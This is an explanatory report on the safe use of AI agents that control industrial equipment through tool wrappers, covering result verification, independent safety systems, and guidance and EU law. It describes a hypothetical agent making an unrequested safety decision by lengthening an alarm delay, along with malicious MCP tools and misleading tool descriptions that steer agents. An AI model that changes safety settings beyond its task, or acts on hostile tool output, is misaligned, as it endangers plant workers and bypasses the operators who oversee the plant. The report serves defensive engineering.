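A reading that only repeats the command looks normal even while the water overflows. Reading the variable again doesn't help, and telling the agent to verify its work wouldn't help either if it could get no other reading. The separate level sensor shows 40 litres too many after two minutes, which leaves 18 minutes to act.

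The Top 20 recommends this comparison. One of its examples is a tank with a metered pump, where the change in volume should equal the flow over the same period. It also suggests comparing a boiler's temperature rise with the heat its burner has added.

An engineer has to decide how large a discrepancy should raise an alarm. With a threshold of 40 litres, the alarm comes when a tenth of the remaining room is gone. If the valve had stuck fully open, the tank would gain 40 litres a minute, and the alarm would come after one minute, with nine left. If it had stuck at 25%, the tank would gain 2.5 litres a minute, and the alarm would come after 16 minutes, with 144 left. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms. In a tank with a base of two square metres, 40 litres raises the level by two centimetres, and sloshing could easily cause a change that small.

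The level sensor can also miss the fault. If customers started drawing 30 litres a minute, the level would hold steady even though the valve was still stuck, and the tank would start filling again when demand fell. A flow meter on the inlet would reveal the fault in both cases.

The PLC is the best place to compare the valve position with the level, because it can do so on every scan without relying on an agent to decide to check. If the agent instead received both readings through one wrapper, a fault in that wrapper could falsify both, and the level would no longer be an independent check.

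### Looking before trying again

An agent that learns the water is rising might send "20%" again. If the valve is stuck, resending the command wastes time. In other cases, it can do damage, because the first command may have worked even though the agent received an error.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that checks the system's state after an unclear reply and classifies the action as done, not done or not yet known. The wrapper retries only if the action was not done. It also gives every attempt at an action the same label, so that a system that supports such labels can ignore repeats.

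The agents in the test did simulated office work, such as activating a customer's account and sending one welcome message. The researchers introduced faults such as lost replies and half-finished changes. At the highest fault level, agents that simply retried produced duplicate actions in 72% of runs on the customer task and 76% on an invoice task. With the new wrapper, both rates fell to 20%. The success rate on the customer task rose from 64% to 100%, although some runs with duplicates evidently counted as successes.

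A separate comparison suggests that the checking did most of the good:

| After an unclear reply | Task success | Duplicate actions |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at once | 58% | 42% |
| Check, but never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The two versions with a check are too close to rank, since the differences are small and the researchers ran each setting only 25 times in their main test. Still, it is encouraging for plants that an agent that never retried did about as well as one that retried. When each attempt moves a machine, telling an operator "the valve may not have moved" is often better than retrying.

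A wrapper must check the actual result, and only after the change has had time to happen. One that confirms only that a record exists can miss that half of its contents are absent, just as one that rereads the valve's variable can miss that the valve is stuck. A large valve may need 30 seconds to move, so a check after one second would read the old position and wrongly report that the command had failed.

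The Top 20 recommends timing each operation and raising an alarm if it takes much longer or shorter than it physically should. A wrapper could base its delay on the operation's normal time, waiting for the valve to finish its usual travel and then long enough for the level to respond.

### Alarms on change, signatures and pinned versions

A default input is a weak point because nobody notices when it changes. Green and colleagues suggest adding a small piece of PLC code that, on every scan, compares an important value with what it should be and alerts the operators if the two differ. Their example is a communication link whose speed should always be 9,600. For the tank, one line of logic could raise an alert whenever the alarm delay is not zero.

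Someone has to list the values that should never change, and may leave one out. As a backstop for critical alarms, the Top 20 has the PLC monitor both the alarm and the conditions that should trigger it, and report any mismatch. If the water is too high but the alarm doesn't sound, the operators find out, whichever setting silenced it.

To detect changes to the program itself, the Top 20 recommends a checksum or cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from the program and changes if the program does. The plant records the value after testing and raises an alarm if a later value differs. PLCs generally can't calculate hashes while running, and trying might crash them, so engineering software often has to do it. The check then depends on the workstation, which Stuxnet had compromised.

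An agent's application could similarly store a hash of every tool's name, description and inputs, and refuse to use a tool that had changed until someone reviewed it. This would reveal changes to the description but not to the code behind it. Digital signatures and version pinning cover the code. A signature shows that a package came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since, while pinning keeps the plant on the version it tested.

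No experiments seem to measure how much either safeguard protects agents, but known incidents show some of their limits. A signature proves where a tool came from, not how it behaves. The impostor behind postmark-mcp could have signed every version, including the one that copied people's emails. The signature would have helped only users who knew which key belonged to Postmark. Attackers who take over a genuine project, as happened with MemOS, may be able to sign their malware with the project's own key. An honest developer can also sign a tool whose description is wrong.

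Pinning would have protected people who had installed an earlier, harmless version of postmark-mcp, but not those who first installed it after the harmful change. A pinned version also keeps its old flaws until someone tests and approves a newer one. Pinning a server doesn't by itself freeze the packages it depends on or any code that runs on a provider's computers.

Making the code public isn't a sufficient safeguard either. Derbyshire and colleagues found the default-input weakness in open-source blocks that anyone could have inspected. They proposed a shared review scheme in which volunteers would scan each block for malware, read its code and manual with the Top 20 in mind, and run a vulnerability scanner on it in a real PLC. The volunteers would then publish the corrected block with its history, and flag it for another review once it reached a certain age or someone reported a related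 flaw. The scheme was still only a proposal when the paper was published.

A scheme like this would also make signatures more useful for agents' tools. A signature from a reviewer who had tested a wrapper on real equipment would give a plant some evidence of how the wrapper behaves, which the developer's own signature can't provide.

Green and colleagues also propose filling unused PLC memory with random data to make blocks harder for intruders to recognise. This safeguard has no sensible counterpart for agents, since MCP servers list their tools openly.

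### A safety system the agent cannot reach

Plants with serious hazards also have a safety instrumented system. According to ISA's *The impact of safety instrumented system isolation*, this system shuts a process down to a safe state when something goes wrong. It acts on its own measurements, whatever the ordinary controller reports.

*Engineering 101*, by the engineering consultancy E2G, explains that the international standard IEC 61511 requires the safety system to be independent of the ordinary controls. If the two share a sensor, a controller or a valve, one fault can disable both. In the tank example, a safety system that responded to high water by closing the inlet valve would fail, because that valve has stuck. The system needs its own level switch and either a second valve or a way to cut power to the supply pump.

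A level switch that cuts the pump's power doesn't have to be adapted for agents, because it works the same way whether the problem is caused by a stuck valve, an intruder or a model that dropped a minus sign. The plant only has to keep the agent from changing the switch. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, where the consequences justify it, safety mechanisms should not rely on values that other software can change through the same interface as the ordinary controls. An alarm whose delay is stored in the tank's PLC may be useful, but it isn't an independent safety mechanism by that standard.

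The 61508 Association (2017), an industry group for functional safety, set out to write guidance for buyers because products that combine control and safety can weaken the separation between the two. An agent could weaken that separation further if an engineer connected it to a combined system to read harmless data and the connection also allowed changes to the safety settings.

Attackers have also targeted safety systems. *Safety Systems*, a set of teaching notes, gives the TRITON malware as an example. NIST warns that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack. A second, identical controller helps if the first breaks down, but an attacker who can get into the first can probably get into the second.

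A safety system also covers only the dangers its designers anticipated. It should stop a tank from overflowing, but it won't detect that an agent has been running the pump slightly too fast for a month.

### When a check is slow or wrong

All these checks take time, but the measured delays are small where ordinary code does the checking. DCP added no noticeable delay, and the airline gates only read a few records and applied a rule, without calling another model. Checking a physical result takes longer because water and valves take time to move. In the tank example, waiting two minutes for evidence is acceptable because the tank won't overflow for 20 minutes. In a process that becomes dangerous within seconds, the PLC and the safety system have to act without waiting for an agent.

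Wrong checks are a more serious problem. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, the cancellation gate had been right all 161 times it blocked something, but the baggage gate had been right only 2 of 42 times (5%). Both were short, predictable code, but predictable code repeats any mistake written into it. Even correct refusals didn't always help. In one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which never found a permitted way to finish.

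Sensors can also mislead a check. At the plant that Joo and Kim studied, one humidity sensor reads too high, so the operators don't rely on it, and a status signal that reports normal operation can hide an abnormal cycle. An agent that didn't know this could check a correct result against a bad sensor. In tests on the plant's past records, agents given a detailed description of the equipment, including its sensors' known faults, avoided the most tempting misjudgement about 20 percentage points more often. The agents seldom used lessons from past incidents when they had to search a journal for them.

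Engineers also have to decide whether a broken check should allow or refuse a command, and the right choice depends on the command as well as the equipment. The airline gates allow an action if their own code crashes, which avoids blocking legitimate bookings. For a command to open the tank's inlet valve, refusing would be safer. But if the tank is about to overflow, a broken check that refuses the command to close the valve could cause the flood.

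## What do official guidance and law ask of a plant that connects an agent?

Security agencies advise plants to keep language models out of safety decisions, give agents as little access as possible and have a person approve important actions. This advice is voluntary. Binding EU rules on machines, software and high-risk AI are taking effect in stages until 2028, but a plant's agent may fall outside the strictest of them. Neither the guidance nor these laws fully settle who is responsible for a faulty tool wrapper.

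### Keeping models away from safety decisions

The main guidance for plants is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on December 3, 2025. CISA wrote it with eight other agencies, and together they represent the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

The agencies' firmest warning is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because a model may be unreliable and can give operators plausible but false information. By safety they mean physical safety, so a model should not decide whether to close the tank's inlet valve when the water is high.

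An agent can choose a pump speed within limits that the PLC enforces without making a safety decision, but it can easily make one during other routine work. If it lengthens the alarm delay to stop nuisance alarms, it has made a safety decision, even if its task was only to tidy up the alarm list.

For ordinary control, the agencies advise plants to limit what AI can do without a human in the loop. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want every process that uses AI to be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation.

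The agencies prefer that plants push data out to an AI system, so that the AI needs no standing access to the plant's network. For example, the plant could send the tank's level to an outside database every minute, and the agent could read it there. When an agent reads the level through an MCP tool instead, each reading usually starts with a request sent into the plant.

An agent that reads the level from the database would sometimes see a value that was a minute old, but someone who hijacked the agent could not reach the PLC through the database. The agent also could not change the pump's speed through it, so a plant that wants its agent to write values has to depart from the design the agencies prefer.

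The agencies also encourage plants to demand that vendors supply a software bill of materials, explain where any AI model runs, and tell customers if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The plant should also be able to switch AI features off. These demands can help a plant that buys AI as part of a control system, but the developer of a free wrapper has no contract with the plant and no obligation to reply.

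### What the guidance leaves out about wrappers

The December guidance covers AI agents but never mentions tool wrappers, tool calls or MCP. The closest passage advises plants to list their AI components and "other components reliant on the AI", and to log their inputs and outputs. A wrapper arguably belongs on that list, although the agent relies on the wrapper at least as much as the reverse.

An engineer would have to work out the rest by inference:

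| What the agencies advise | What it could mean for a wrapper |
|---|---|
| List AI components and log their inputs and outputs | Record each wrapper's version, every call and every reply |
| Log the AI under its own identity | Give the agent a separate account from the operators' screens |
| Ask for a software bill of materials | Find out which other packages the wrapper depends on |
| Keep the ability to switch AI features off | Be able to remove the write tools without stopping the PLC |
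| Train staff to check AI output against other sensors | Compare "pump stopped" with a flow meter |

The last row is the most valuable because it requires evidence that doesn't come from the AI. The bill of materials is less helpful here because it can show that a wrapper contains a package with a known flaw, but not that a "successfully wrote" message means only that a variable changed.

### Guidance about agents that sends plants elsewhere

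*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives tools much more attention. The agencies warn that misleading descriptions can make agents choose tools unreliably, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They recommend an approved list of tools and versions, regular security checks of everything on it, and human-readable logs of tool use. They also say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

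The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They don't say whether running a pump qualifies, but they suggest classifying actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone could reverse them. A small change to the pump's speed is easy to reverse. A change to the alarm delay is also easy to reverse, but only if someone notices it, so changing the delay is a poor choice of task for an agent acting alone.

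The agencies suggest having redundant agents validate each other's outputs, but this helped little in Jeffries's tests when the checking models read the same incomplete tool output. The agencies' advice to confirm critical facts against several sources is more promising.

This guidance discusses tools, but it is for ordinary IT systems and refers readers with OT to the December document for advice on governing AI. That document is about plants but doesn't discuss tools, so an engineer looking for help with a plant's wrappers won't find guidance specific to them in either document.

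The US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) gives the most specific advice on wrappers, though it doesn't mention industrial control. The agency recommends checking every tool input against a defined format, an expected range and the context in which the tool will use it. It warns that a server can often gain new abilities after a user has approved it, without anyone asking the user again. It also notes that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating a command is harmless, so developers have to handle that themselves.

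The NSA advises treating every tool's output as untrusted, even if the tool has been vetted, but the checks it describes look mainly for hidden instructions, forbidden words and excessive length. An output of "Pump stopped" would pass all of them even if the pump was still running. To cover silent failures, a plant would need to combine the NSA's advice with the December advice about other sensors.

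### Treating the agent like an outside contractor

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US departments and agencies, gives advice that mostly suits an AI agent as well as a visiting contractor, although it doesn't discuss AI. Zero trust means nobody gets access just because they are already inside the network. The plant checks who is asking, in what circumstances and at what risk, and assumes an intruder may already have got in.

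One recommendation is to set separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. The agent's account could then write P-101's speed but only read the tank's alarm delay.

CISA and its partners also want every change to go through a formal review. Engineers assess whether the change will work and whether it could affect safety or disrupt production. A manager then authorises it, and the plant makes a full backup immediately before and after the change. For agents, this review would cover the first connection and each update to a wrapper. A plant could hardly follow the procedure for a hosted tool that the provider changes without notice.

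According to the guide, plants should not copy office security wholesale. Operators must always have emergency access, so an approval system for agents should never prevent a person from stopping a pump.

Zero trust mainly controls who can connect and what they can do. It doesn't establish whether a wrapper's reports are true.

### What binds, and from when

CISA states that the December guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law. Voluntary advice can still influence what others expect of a plant. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), predicts that compliance expectations will rise after the guidance on agents, and advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks.

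The EU has gone further, with laws that place duties mainly on companies that make or sell products:

| Rules | Who has most of the duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Makers of machines | January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products and software | September 2026 for reporting, December 2027 for most other duties |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Providers of high-risk AI, with some duties for users | December 2, 2027 |
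| AI Act, AI built into regulated products | Providers of high-risk AI | August 2, 2028 |
| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it | None |

The dates for the Machinery Regulation and the Cyber Resilience Act are those the EU originally adopted, but the AI Act's dates are new. According to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, the duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them because the standards companies need in order to comply were late.

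Under the AI Act, AI is high-risk if it is a safety component in, among other things, the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This provision could cover an agent at a waterworks but would not cover one at a brewery. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. Companies that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and follow the instructions for use.

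Much of what the law requires depends on whether a system counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, also narrows the definition of that term. According to its introductory text, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant solely for user assistance, automation or optimising performance don't qualify.

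An agent sold to save electricity by adjusting P-101 might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even though a wrong speed could make the tank overflow. This isn't certain, because the introductory text guides how courts read the law but doesn't replace its articles, and the original definition also covered components whose failure would endanger people or property. The word "optimisation" in a brochure may not be enough to exempt the agent.

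Machinery is partly covered by separate rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that harmonised standards on AI are not yet available under that regulation, but its essential health and safety requirements still apply in full.

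The Cyber Resilience Act may apply more directly to wrappers, because it covers software that companies sell separately. It requires manufacturers to design products securely and deal with vulnerabilities. A commercial wrapper that let strangers change a pump's speed would clearly be a concern under this law, but a wrapper that reported "pump stopped" too early might not be, because the fault could have nothing to do with security.

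IEC 62443 has separate parts for companies that run plants, contractors that install and maintain their systems, and product manufacturers. This division of roles is useful, but the part on component security dates from 2019, before agents began calling tools. CISA and its partners note in the December guidance that international AI standards are mostly aligned with IT. A buyer therefore can't use a PLC's certificate to judge a wrapper that someone connects to it later.

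### Who answers for a faulty wrapper

The December guidance advises plants to agree on responsibilities with the AI's manufacturer, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator (a contractor that assembles and installs control systems). The guidance on agents advises organisations to define legal accountability in their policies. The agencies let the parties decide how to divide that responsibility.

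Suppose a wrapper confuses percentages with hertz, so P-101 runs at full speed when an operator asks for 50%. If a vendor sold the wrapper for use with that pump, the vendor is the obvious party to hold responsible. If an integrator installed a free wrapper, the plant's best claim is probably against the integrator under their contract, because open-source licences usually disclaim liability. If the plant's own engineer downloaded the wrapper and enabled writing, the plant may have no one else to claim against.

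EU law leaves a gap around free wrappers. The Cyber Resilience Act generally exempts open-source software that its developer supplies non-commercially, though a company that builds such software into a product must still check that the software doesn't compromise the product's security. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with the suppliers of its tools and components, but exempts suppliers who publish these under a free and open-source licence. Individual developers wrote many of the servers that connect agents to PLCs, so this gap could matter a great deal.

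A plant can also take on a manufacturer's duties without meaning to. Under the AI Act, a company that gives a general-purpose assistant a high-risk job can become its provider. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for anyone who alters a machine, even digitally, in a way its maker didn't plan and that creates a new hazard requiring certain protective measures. It is unclear when connecting an agent's write tool would meet that test.

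Responsibility is hardest to assign when every component has worked as intended, as in the silent failure with P-101 in manual mode. The wrapper's developer can point to an accurate message, and the integrator can point to a test that passed with the pump in automatic mode. In their guidance on agents, the agencies acknowledge that long chains of decisions and scattered logs can make the cause of an error hard to find.

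The company running the plant will probably bear responsibility first, since it chose to connect the agent and can best compare the wrapper's reports with the equipment. Krotofil's objection to blaming owners for flaws they can't see still applies, especially to a hosted tool whose code the plant can't inspect. A contract could require the supplier to state exactly what each success message means and to announce changes in advance. It could also name who tests the wrapper against the real pump after each update.
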